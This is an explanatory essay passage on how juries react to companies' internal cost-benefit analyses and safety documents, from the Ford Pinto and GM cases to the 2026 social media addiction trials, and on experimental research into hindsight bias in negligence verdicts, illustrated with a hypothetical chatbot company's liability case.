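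In 1972 another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Their lawyers blamed the fuel tank's position behind the rear axle. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports that the jury awarded about $3.1 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that amount in 1981.

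The case is famous for a document in which Ford staff compared the cost of preventing fires with the value of the lives saved. They estimated that a design change would cost $11 per vehicle, or $137.5 million for 12.5 million vehicles. It would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, along with 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued these benefits at just under $50 million, so the change did not seem worthwhile.

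In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz refuted the common belief that Ford used this calculation to decide that paying Pinto victims was cheaper than fixing the Pinto. Ford prepared the analysis for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to oppose a proposed rule. It concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered cars and light trucks from every manufacturer, and it estimated costs to society, not Ford's legal bills. Ford produced it in 1973, after Grimshaw's accident, so it could not have influenced the design of the car he was in.

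The economist Viscusi criticizes the $200,000 figure because it reflects the compensation courts typically award for a death, which is mostly lost income. Schwartz points out that NHTSA itself had published almost the same figure. Both can be right, since NHTSA's estimate also consisted mainly of lost earnings. The figure decided the outcome, because the change would have been worthwhile at any value above about $700,000 per life.

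Accounts differ on whether the jurors saw this analysis. Viscusi writes that it was used in court to portray Ford as callous, but Schwartz writes that the judge kept it out of evidence. The jurors had other reasons to punish Ford. According to the appeal court's opinion, Ford's crash tests had shown fuel leaking at about 20 miles an hour, and possible fixes cost between about $2 and $15 a car. In one report, Ford staff recommended delaying fixes until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

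Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, but its record was worse for fires after rear-end collisions. The verdict against Ford was probably reasonable, even though the best-known reason given for it is mostly wrong.

The recommendation to delay fixes appeared again in *Ford v. Stubblefield* (1984), a Georgia case about a girl who burned to death in the back seat of a Mustang II. Jurors awarded $8 million in punitive damages, and the appeal court found the evidence sufficient. In another Ford document, someone called a $2 million cost difference "marginal". Viscusi explains that economists use this word for any additional cost, however large, but to most people it means trivial. Jurors could similarly misunderstand the tester at the chatbot company if she wrote that the failure rate was "acceptable" and meant only that it was below the threshold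 for release.

### Putting a price on lives

Government agencies also compare the cost of safety measures with the lives they save, using a figure called the value of a statistical life. Economists calculate it from what people accept in return for small risks. For example, if 10,000 workers each received an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, they would receive $9.1 million a year in total, and on average one of them would die each year. Viscusi uses this $9.1 million figure, which the US Department of Transportation was using when he wrote.

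In 1973 the General Motors engineer Edward Ivey did a similar calculation, valuing each life at $200,000. He concluded that preventing every death from fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively".

His memo became important in a case about a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. A speeding drunk driver had hit the car from behind, severely burning Patricia Anderson, her four children and a family friend. Her lawyers said GM could have moved the fuel tank to a safer place for $8.59 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded the six victims $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror said afterwards, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

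The jurors thought GM had set too low a value on life, and by economists' standards they were right. Viscusi calculates that at $7 million per life, a value in line with research around the time of the trial, preventing the fire deaths would be worth $77 per car, far more than the $8.59 cost of moving the tank. His comparison overstates the benefit, because moving the tank would not prevent every fire death. But the change would be worth its cost if it prevented only about one in nine of them.

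Viscusi still doubts that a better calculation would have saved GM. Another juror complained of "no evidence" that the car was as safe as GM could have made it. No car would meet that standard, because a manufacturer can always spend more on safety.

Chrysler faced a similar argument over a minivan's rear door latch. In 1994, six-year-old Sergio Jimenez, who was not wearing a seat belt, was thrown from his mother's Dodge Caravan and killed after she ran a red light. A stronger latch would have cost $0.50 per vehicle, plus $100,000 for new tooling. In 1997 the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* suggests that jurors tend to compare the 50 cents with the child's life, whereas Chrysler had to compare the cost for all its minivans with a small chance of an accident in each. Chrysler itself did not think the latch posed a significant risk.

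Courts reduced or overturned most of these awards. The judge in the Malibu case cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion, and the parties later settled. In 2001, a federal appeals court threw out the punitive award against Chrysler because the evidence did not support it, and ordered a new trial on the rest of the case. In an earlier case about GM pickup trucks, a Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, based on $20 for each truck on the road plus an extra $1 million. An appeals court overturned that verdict. Jurors in that case had repeatedly told an interviewer that "they knew", meaning GM had known about the danger.

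Viscusi focuses on cases that ended in very large awards, so his examples can't show that jurors punish companies for writing down a cost calculation. Juries may have seen similar memos in other trials and found for the company. In each of his cases the company also left out a safety measure, and the omission could be what angered the jurors.

### Viscusi's experiments

To separate the effect of a company's calculation from the effect of its decision, Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults a written case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have cost $400 per car, or $40 million in total, and prevented an expected ten deaths, which works out to $4 million per life saved. The company had kept the old design, people had died, and a court had awarded the families $800,000 in compensatory damages. After the case, the company changed its future designs. Participants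 read standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award any and how much.

Each group read a different account of how the company had made its decision. In a follow-up study, Viscusi tested two more versions, with over 100 people reading each.

| How the company decided | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost analysis; it thought the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
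| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the court's compensation figure | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, NHTSA's figure at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: an engineer did an analysis, but the company never used it | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: the company used an analysis and explained that similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

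The company that placed the highest dollar value on a life paid the most. In the abstract of *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to adjust from whatever number comes to mind first. Jurors who wanted to show the company that it had undervalued life had to name a figure above the company's own. They could do that with a modest award when the company's value was $800,000, but a $3 million value pushed awards up.

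In the follow-up, explaining the purpose of the analysis brought the median award back to the level for a company that had done none. The share favoring punishment fell from 85% to 76%, but with groups of about 100, that difference could easily be chance. GM had made an argument like the one in the fourth version, saying that Ivey's memo had played no part in its designs, but that argument did not help much in the experiment.

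Viscusi's conclusion that jurors punish even sound analysis is too strong. Most participants wanted to punish the company whether or not it had done an analysis, so the analysis affected the size of the award much more than the decision to make one. The soundness of the analysis is also questionable. A change that costs $4 million per life saved isn't worthwhile if a life is valued at $3 million, but it is at the $7 million that Viscusi uses in his criticism of GM, so participants who thought the company should have made the change had a good economic argument.

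The experiment also had the usual limits of a short written simulation, with no defense lawyer and no deliberation. In a real trial, a judge might not have let jurors consider punitive damages against a company that believed the risk was insignificant.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun accepted Viscusi's results but questioned his explanation, which was hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun points out that a test for hindsight bias has to compare people who know the outcome with people who don't. All of Viscusi's participants knew that people had died. The experiment varied only the company's reasoning, so the reasoning must explain the difference in awards.

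MacCoun suggests that some jurors disagree with risk analysis as a way to make decisions about lives. If so, the awards reflect a clash of values, and teaching jurors about probability wouldn't change the awards much. Viscusi did not ask participants whether they thought the accident had been likely, which would have helped show whether they objected to risk analysis or misjudged the probability.

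A study published in 2000 by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues supports MacCoun. Participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick boy and spending $1 million on other hospital needs. They disapproved of an administrator who chose the other needs. They also thought less of one who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him immediately. People apparently object to someone even considering the trade, which could hurt a company whose files record months of careful deliberation.

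Viscusi wants the law to protect companies that do the cost-benefit calculation properly. If a company used government methods and the Department of Transportation's value of life, and the safety measure still failed the test, only the company could show the analysis to the jury. Like the privilege for safety reviews that Taylor proposed, this is attractive because a company that fears its analysis will be used against it may stop doing any. GM staff were later told to avoid words such as "defect". But jurors would see the analysis only when the company wanted them to, and a company could choose its assumptions with the protection in mind.

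The chatbot company's records would raise the same problem. Suppose a manager wrote that the filter would cost $500,000 a month and prevent $48,000 of harm, assuming that one harmful reply in 10,000 leads to a serious injury. Under the Hand formula, that comparison could be a good defense to negligence. Viscusi's results suggest that it would also give jurors a figure to exceed when setting damages. The company would do better to explain what it spent the money on instead, especially if it could show that this spending prevented more injuries.

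### Are jurors harder on companies?

Valerie Hans also studied how jurors treat businesses. In an experiment with David Ermann, published in 1989, students read about workers who fell ill after clearing land that contained toxic waste. Some read that a Mr. Jones had hired the workers, and others read that the Jones Corporation had. The students judged the corporation more reckless than the man, although both had done the same thing.

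In a 1996 study by MacCoun, mock jurors treated a corporation more harshly than a wealthy individual, but treated wealthy and poor individuals alike. This is evidence that companies' greater wealth doesn't explain the harsher treatment. People seem to expect more of a company because its larger staff and greater expertise make it better able to foresee harm. The law partly reflects this expectation, because it holds a manufacturer to the standard of an expert in its field.

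Jurors who hold companies to this higher standard can still be skeptical of plaintiffs. For *Business on Trial* (2000), Hans drew on interviews with jurors from real cases involving businesses and found many of them suspicious of the people suing. They often asked whether the plaintiff had been careless or was exaggerating an injury. Jurors who see a damaging company document may therefore expect a lot of the plaintiff as well as the company.

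A company can raise the standard further by writing its own safety rules. If the chatbot company's policy forbade release until the rate of harmful crisis replies was below 1 in 10,000, jurors wouldn't need an expert to see that 3 in 10,000 was too high. Courts generally let jurors consider a broken internal rule as evidence of negligence but don't treat it as proof. Otherwise, a company with a strict rule could be worse off than one with no rule. Jurors may find the distinction hard to apply, since they may naturally ask why a company would write a rule it considered unnecessary.

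### The case against Instagram and YouTube

The K.G.M. trial is a recent example of how jurors use a company's internal documents. *High stakes as country's first social media addiction trial nears*, a commentary from the Washington think tank AEI, describes the claims as negligence and negligent failure to warn. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore had to show how careful the companies had been, which depended largely on what the companies knew.

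Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes internal Meta documents about attracting young users that K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury. In one, someone wrote that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep using Instagram as rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. K.G.M. said she started using YouTube at six. Reports differ on whether she joined Instagram at nine or 11.

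These documents are better evidence of motive than of knowledge of harm. A company can want young customers without believing that its product hurts them. But the memo on 11-year-olds suggests that Meta knew children below its minimum age were using Instagram. In his closing argument, K.G.M.'s lawyer Mark Lanier also pointed to documents that he said showed top officials at both companies knew their products were harming young people.

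Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. He asked why people would keep using the product if they weren't having a good experience. That argument is weak in a case about addiction, though sensible for most products, because addicted people keep using things that make them unhappy.

The companies focused mainly on causation. Meta's lawyers emphasized K.G.M.'s difficult home life, including records of emotional and physical abuse, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's lawyers compared the service to television and said she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for about a minute a day on average, as Huamani and Ortutay reported. But K.G.M. only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, so other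 causes did not defeat her claim.

The jurors voted 10 to 2 that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). They assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility and YouTube 30%, so Meta's share of the $6 million total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

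K.G.M.'s lawyers said the evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury. They may be right, but they had reasons to say so, with thousands of similar suits still pending. The jurors deliberated for nine days, which suggests that the documents did not settle everything. The verdict form reveals little about how they read the documents, because the question was whether each company knew or should have known of the danger. A juror could answer yes because the documents seemed to prove actual knowledge, or because the companies ought to have looked harder. The finding of malice, oppression or fraud is more informative, since it required clear and convincing evidence of more than carelessness.

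Judge Kuhl let the verdict stand on June 9 (Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)). In her ruling, quoted in a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers (Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026)), she wrote that substantial evidence showed "a willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of Instagram's young users, and that YouTube had put its profits ahead of their safety. She was deciding whether the evidence could support the jury's findings, so the ruling doesn't show that she would have reached the same verdict.

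The companies' main legal arguments are that the First Amendment and Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, bar the claims. Kuhl rejected both because she found evidence that the design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). If an appeals court disagrees, it could throw out the verdict without questioning what the jurors concluded from the documents about the companies' knowledge.

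### New Mexico and the trials that ended early

The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general. State investigators had posed as children on Meta's platforms, recorded the sexual solicitations they received and tracked how Meta responded. The jury could therefore compare Meta's public statements about safety with its internal files and with what happened to users who appeared to be children. Jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

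The $375 million was a civil penalty in the state's consumer protection suit over how Meta had treated its consumers in general, so it is not comparable with the damages awarded to K.G.M., who was one injured person. In August, after a second, non-jury phase of the trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered warnings on the platforms and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal.

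A second New Mexico jury found in September that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about matters such as data privacy, hate speech and misinformation (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The jurors had to consider particular statements and decide whether the company knew each one was false. This is closer to scienter in its strict sense than anything the K.G.M. jurors decided.

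The largest case settled before a jury could decide it. When the Oakland trial opened in August, a lawyer for the states said that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health, while Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry (Law360's *'Profits Won'*). About a week later, partway through Adam Mosseri's testimony, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety features to settle the claims of 47 states. Zuckerberg had been due to testify (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

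The internal documents must have affected the size of the settlement, but Meta also faced further state trials and had already lost in Los Angeles and Santa Fe. Because a settlement reflects what a company fears a jury might do, its size doesn't show what this jury thought.

Most of the other 2026 cases also ended without a verdict. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled the first federal test case in May, days before trial (Daily Journal's *3 social media giants settle with first bellwether plaintiff* (2026)). Meta settled the second Los Angeles case, brought by two teenagers, on October 30, just after jury selection began. Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2 (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

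Another Los Angeles plaintiff, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection. He had settled with the other three companies, but Meta said it paid him nothing (Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*). His lawyers presumably had access to many of the same Meta documents. His decision is a reminder that a company's files can be just as damaging in a weak case as in a strong one, because much of the case is about the plaintiff rather than the company.

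### When damaging documents aren't enough

Juries have often seen embarrassing documents and still ruled for the company, or awarded the plaintiff much less than the documents might suggest. In 1988 a New Jersey jury heard the case of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. Her lawyers had obtained internal tobacco company papers about the dangers of smoking. The jurors rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy and found Cipollone 80% responsible for her own illness. They awarded her husband $400,000 from one company, but an appeal court later overturned that award.

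Judges can also keep the documents from the jury. In 1980 Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in a burning Pinto. The judge excluded most of Ford's internal papers, partly because they concerned earlier models, and the jury acquitted the company. A criminal case requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so Ford might have won even if the jury had seen them.

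The trials over the painkiller Vioxx show that a company's documents can sway jurors but don't always win the case. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In the first trial, in Texas, Mark Lanier, representing the widow of a man who had died while taking Vioxx, used Merck's internal emails to portray the company as putting sales first. The jury awarded $253 million, including $229 million in punitive damages, a figure jurors took from a Merck estimate of what it would gain by delaying a stronger warning. In 2008 an appeal court threw out the whole award because there wasn't enough evidence that Vioxx had caused the man's death. Merck won most of the other Vioxx trials that reached a verdict, although plaintiffs had access to many of the same documents.

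Roundup plaintiffs have also had embarrassing Monsanto emails, including one in which a scientist proposed that company staff write research papers for outside experts to sign. Monsanto's owner, Bayer, has still won most of the recent trials. Evidence that a company manipulated research is a good reason to distrust it, but does not establish that its product caused a particular person's cancer.

Jurors may still use the documents to decide causation, reasoning that a company that behaved so badly must have caused the harm. The judge in Edwin Hardeman's case split the trial to address this. Jurors first decided whether Roundup had caused his lymphoma, without hearing most of the evidence about Monsanto's conduct. They saw the company's emails only after finding that Roundup had caused it, and then awarded $75 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $20 million.

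Splitting the trial puts plaintiffs at a disadvantage because the documents may contain evidence about causation, such as a company scientist's private opinion that the product is dangerous. Jurors who hear the science without hearing about the people involved also miss part of the story. In the chatbot case, a judge could ask jurors to decide whether the harmful reply contributed to the user's injury before they saw the tester's report. The family's lawyer would object that the report is relevant to that question, because the tester described the three failures in detail and explained why she thought such replies were dangerous. The company's lawyer would answer that the tester had never met the user.

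## Judging foreseeability after the harm has happened

Jurors in the chatbot case know from the first day that a user was harmed. After they hear his family testify, the tester's figure of 3 harmful replies in 10,000 conversations may look like an obvious warning. The head of product read the same figure before anyone was harmed. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable company could have expected at that point, so the jurors have to set aside their knowledge of the harm.

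Hindsight bias makes it hard to judge foreseeability after the harm has happened. People who learn how something ended come to feel that it was almost inevitable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described this in 1975 and called it "creeping determinism". *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) gives the example of a New Jersey court that in 1931 penalized the executors of an estate for not selling its shares before the 1929 crash. The court said it had been common knowledge that "a crash was almost sure to occur". If that had been true, few people would have been willing to buy the shares.

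Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when they know how risky it was. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes an experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey on a surgeon's decision to perform a heart operation. All the participants knew that the operation kills 8% of patients, but those who read that it had succeeded rated the decision more favorably than those who read that it had failed. Giving jurors the correct risk might therefore remove hindsight bias without removing outcome bias.

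### The flood experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could raise the bridge if ice and debris piled up beneath it. A flood would cause $1 million of damage, so under the Hand formula the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Participants received this cutoff and judged the chance of a flood from about half an hour of recorded testimony. One witness said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge.

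Some participants heard the testimony as a planning hearing, before the city had decided, and 24% of them chose to hire the operator. Others heard it as a trial in which the city had not hired an operator, a barge and ice had blocked the river in the bridge's first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The judge on the recording told them to rely only on the information available when the city decided, but 57.7% found the city liable.

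Another group heard the same trial with warnings added. The judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways things might have turned out differently. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine that the flood had never happened. In this group, 56.0% found the city liable, about the same as without the warnings. Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that asking people to imagine other outcomes is too weak. In experiments where the technique had worked, participants had to write down reasons or supporting facts.

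The experiment has some weaknesses. Some participants may have decided who should win and then chosen a flood probability above or below 10% to match. Those who ruled against the city put the yearly chance of a flood at about 16% in the hearing and 18% in the trial, while those who ruled for it put the chance at about 7% in both. The researchers also left out the burden of proof, which might have helped the city.

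Kamin and Rachlinski also raised the possibility that people underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, the participants in the trial may have judged the river's danger more accurately. But the city would still have lost for not taking a precaution that three-quarters of the people in its position thought unnecessary.

### The railroad experiment

Hastie and Viscusi compared 277 ordinary citizens, recruited through a survey firm, with 95 state judges, recruited through a training program in law and economics. In the case they used, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, had ordered a railroad to stop using a hazardous stretch of track until it made repairs. In the foresight version, participants decided whether to lift the order. In the hindsight version, the railroad had legally kept running trains, one had derailed and polluted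 a river, and participants decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages.

*Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) also reports the citizens' results, so the two papers are not independent evidence. About half of the citizens were instructed to decide as jurors, and the rest gave their personal opinion.

| Participants | Against the railroad, foresight | Against the railroad, hindsight | Average estimated chance of a serious accident, foresight | Same estimate, hindsight |
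|---|---|---|---|---|
| All citizens | 33% | 67% | 34% | 59% |
| Citizens deciding as jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| Citizens giving a personal opinion | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

Under the Hand formula, the railroad was negligent to skip $2.3 million in repairs if the chance of an accident causing a $24 million loss was above about 9.6%. The average estimate in every group was above that threshold, even among people who did not know about the accident. But punitive damages require more than negligence, and the judges seem to have applied that distinction, since none of those who put the chance of an accident below 35% voted to punish the railroad.

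Among citizens who read that the accident had caused $240,000 of damage, 66% favored punitive damages, even though the repairs cost almost ten times that much. When the loss was $24 million, 68% did. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that citizens were not sensitive to costs and benefits. However, a railroad deciding whether to fix its track should consider how much damage a derailment might do, and the one that happens may do less than others could have. Other research suggests that the size of the harm does matter. In a study Peters describes, anesthesiologists reviewing the treatment of injured patients were considerably less likely to call it appropriate if they read that the injury was permanent.

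Hastie and Viscusi recommended that judges, not juries, decide on punitive damages, and suggested exploring whether to abolish such damages altogether.

### The dispute over the railroad experiment

Richard Lempert, who had reviewed 13 difficult trials and found most of the verdicts defensible, thought these recommendations went far beyond the evidence. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (1999), he pointed out that Exxon had helped pay for the research. The company had a strong interest in the conclusion because a jury had ordered it to pay $5 billion in punitive damages over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Lempert did not dismiss the work for that reason. He vouched for Hastie's integrity and noted that Hastie had willingly shared the study's unpublished materials. But he worried that a company can distort the overall picture by choosing which questions to fund, even if every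 study is honest.

He also objected that the participants never deliberated and saw only a 15-minute video. Lawyers in a real trial would spend far longer reconstructing what the railroad knew before the accident.

A more damaging objection is that the two versions differed in more than the accident. People in the foresight version decided whether the government should keep a railroad from using its track, and some may dislike such orders but be willing to punish a careless company. People in the hindsight version also learned that the railroad had already been found negligent, a strong hint that it should have seen the accident coming. Only the foresight version explained that derailments usually do little damage and that many trains carry a single tank car of detergent among a hundred or so cars. The hindsight version described a burst detergent car and a trout hatchery that was "devastated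 and may never recover". Even without hindsight bias, people could have judged the danger differently depending on which version they read.

Lempert also denied that the judges had resisted the bias better than the citizens who decided as jurors. Knowing about the accident raised the judges' average estimate of its probability by 16 percentage points and the citizens' by 19, but the judges' estimate rose more in relative terms, by 80% compared with 51%. The main difference was that the judges started from a lower estimate, perhaps because a program in law and economics attracts judges who are friendlier to business.

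The relative figures make the judges look worse than they should, because an increase from a small number looks large. But the judges' verdicts differed by only four or five people out of 47, which is too few to show how biased the judges were.

Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, replied that judges and citizens had read the same pair of versions, so a flaw in the wording could not explain why the citizens reacted more strongly. This is a reasonable defense of the comparison between citizens and judges, but it doesn't show that hindsight bias caused the citizens' jump from 33% to 67%. Hastie and Viscusi said they firmly disagreed with Lempert's criticisms of their methods but did not give a detailed rebuttal. As for jury deliberation, they cited research suggesting that groups are unlikely to correct a strong bias that their members share.

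They also cited a 2001 study of judges by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich. Conklin quotes the study as finding that judges showed hindsight bias "to the same extent as mock jurors". Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes another study that found the bias in judges' negligence decisions. Hindsight bias is therefore a weak reason to move these decisions from juries to judges.

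The two sides disagreed less about jurors. Lempert accepted that jurors probably show hindsight bias, and that it can lead them to punish conduct that did not look reckless at the time.

### When an accident is real evidence

Lempert also objected that people are often right to raise their estimate of a risk after an accident. Engineers understood the danger of launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather far better after it exploded in 1986. He contrasted this with a vaccine that has caused about 400 serious reactions in 20 million doses, or one in every 50,000. A juror would learn almost nothing new about the risk from one more reaction.

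A version of the railroad case with invented probabilities shows why this matters. Suppose the railroad doesn't know how bad its track is. There is a 90% chance that the track is fairly sound, with a 1% risk of a serious accident each year, and a 10% chance that it is in poor condition, with a 25% risk. Before any accident, the sensible estimate of the yearly risk is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25% = 3.4%.

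This is below the 9.6% threshold, so the railroad can reasonably put off the repairs. (For simplicity, this counts only one year of benefit from the repairs. Repairs that last longer would have a lower threshold.)

Now suppose an accident happens in the first year. Poor track accounts for 2.5 of the 3.4 percentage points, so the chance that the track is poor rises from 10% to 2.5 ÷ 3.4, or about 73.5%. The new estimate of the yearly risk is

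0.735 × 25% + 0.265 × 1% ≈ 18.6%.

The railroad should now make the repairs. The 18.6% figure is valid because the accident is evidence about the track. But a juror who uses that figure to judge the railroad's original decision will find the railroad negligent for a choice that was sensible at the time. The right figure for judging that decision is 3.4%. Hastie and Viscusi similarly argue that it would be unfair to judge the Challenger launch decision by what people learned from the disaster.

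Some of what looks like bias in the experiments may therefore be good reasoning applied to the wrong question. A juror who reasons this way needs a clear instruction to estimate the risk as of a particular date, rather than a warning about bias.

The 3.4% figure does not automatically clear the railroad, because it is based only on what the railroad knew. Suppose an inspection could have revealed the condition of the track. If the track was poor, the railroad would have gained $3.7 million by spending $2.3 million to avoid an expected loss of $6 million. With a 10% chance of poor track, the inspection was worth up to $370,000. If the railroad skipped an inspection that cost $50,000, the plaintiff has a good negligence claim that does not rely on hindsight. For similar reasons, Lempert warned against leniency about poorly understood risks, since it would reward companies for not finding out.

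The chatbot company is in a similar position to the vaccine's maker on harmful replies. It already expected about 600 a month, so one more should barely change anyone's estimate. However, the company did not measure how often a harmful reply leads to a serious injury. If one in 200 does, it should expect about three injuries a month; if one in 10,000 does, about one every 17 months. An injury in the first month would be roughly 16 times as likely under the higher rate, so it would be strong evidence that the higher rate is closer to the truth. Jurors would have to ignore that evidence when they consider what the company could have expected at release, though they could still ask why it had not investigated.

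### How large the bias is

Researchers have combined many experiments on hindsight bias, most of them unrelated to law. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, analyzed 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, covered 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. The two figures are on different scales but describe effects of about the same size.

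A small change in people's estimates can change many verdicts if the estimates cluster around the threshold. This could explain why the share of people who ruled against the city in the flood experiment more than doubled. Bias should therefore matter most in close cases and have little effect when the danger was either obvious or extremely remote.

Most of the legal experiments also find that people judge a harm as more foreseeable once it has happened. Harley, Connolly and Bernstein's *Hindsight bias and law* reviews research on how this bias affects decisions about negligence, medical malpractice, patents and criminal cases. More recently, for *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 people, publishing their plans in advance so they could not adjust their predictions to fit the results. In one experiment, a strawberry farmer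 houses her workers near a river and spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens. Some participants read that nothing went wrong, while others read that a downpour "nobody saw coming" flooded the houses and killed three people. Those who read about the deaths rated a flood as more likely and the farmer as more negligent.

Kneer and Skoczeń then showed both endings side by side to another 84 people. About 80% gave the two farmers the same rating for negligence, and nearly the same probability of a flood. The researchers took this as evidence that most people don't believe the outcome should matter, so people who let it affect their judgment are making an error by their own standards. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because people who were sensibly learning from the flood would also give identical ratings. If two farms face the same risk, a flood at one is also evidence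 about the risk at the other.

No one knows how often hindsight bias changes real verdicts. Peters cites a study of malpractice trials in which doctors won 58% of the cases that their own insurer's consultants had classified as indefensible. Jurors who thought every bad result was foreseeable would not have cleared so many. Peters thinks jurors' suspicion of people who sue may offset the bias. He also points out that most victims of negligence never sue. In a California study, only about one in ten patients injured by negligence filed a claim. If courts corrected only hindsight bias, they might make the whole system less accurate. But people tend to be more sympathetic to doctors than to large companies, so malpractice verdicts may be a poor guide to a trial like the chatbot case.

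### What reduces it

Simple warnings about hindsight have mostly worked poorly, but their timing and wording may matter. Conklin gave 132 people recruited online a short description of a case, and warned half of them about hindsight before they read it. Those who got the warning put the likelihood of injury at an average of 41.9%, compared with 56.0% for the others. This is encouraging, but nobody judged the case without knowing the outcome, so it is unclear whether 41.9% was too high, too low or about right. A judge would also have trouble giving the warning early enough, since jurors learn that someone was harmed almost as soon as they learn what the case is about. Conklin also describes an experiment on auditors in which a mild warning failed and a stronger one worked. The stronger one explained what the auditors couldn't have known and said that using this information against them would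 be unfair.

Defense lawyers can also warn jurors against hindsight. In a 1998 experiment by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington, which Peters describes, knowledge of the outcome raised findings of negligence from 29% to 57%. When the defense lawyer's closing argument urged jurors not to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks" (people who criticize a decision after seeing the result), the figure fell to 37%.

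Another approach is to have people consider other ways events could have turned out. D. Jordan Lowe and Philip Reckers asked members of an Arizona jury pool to rate auditors whose client had later gone bankrupt. Those who first estimated the chances of better outcomes, and suggested another themselves, gave noticeably higher ratings. The exercise removed about two-thirds of the gap in ratings between people who knew about the bankruptcy and people who didn't. But a similar exercise had no effect on practicing state judges in a study that Conklin cites, and courts are unlikely to let lawyers give jurors written exercises. In the chatbot case, the company's lawyer could instead show jurors all 40 test reports from that spring and ask which they would have acted on first.

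Splitting the trial keeps jurors from hearing how badly the plaintiff was hurt until they have decided whether the defendant is liable. Peters reports a 1963 analysis in which defendants won 34% of ordinary trials and 56% of split ones. In a later mock trial, splitting the case cut plaintiffs' success rate from 87.5% to 62.5%, though those who won received more money. Splitting also reduces sympathy, and jurors still know that something went wrong, so these results don't show that it reduces hindsight bias in particular. A split would help the chatbot company little if the jurors knew the case was about a user in crisis.

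Deliberation probably reduces hindsight bias a little. In the few experiments on it, groups of three to five people showed slightly less bias than individuals. Peters suggests that juries of 12 and unanimous verdicts might reduce it further.

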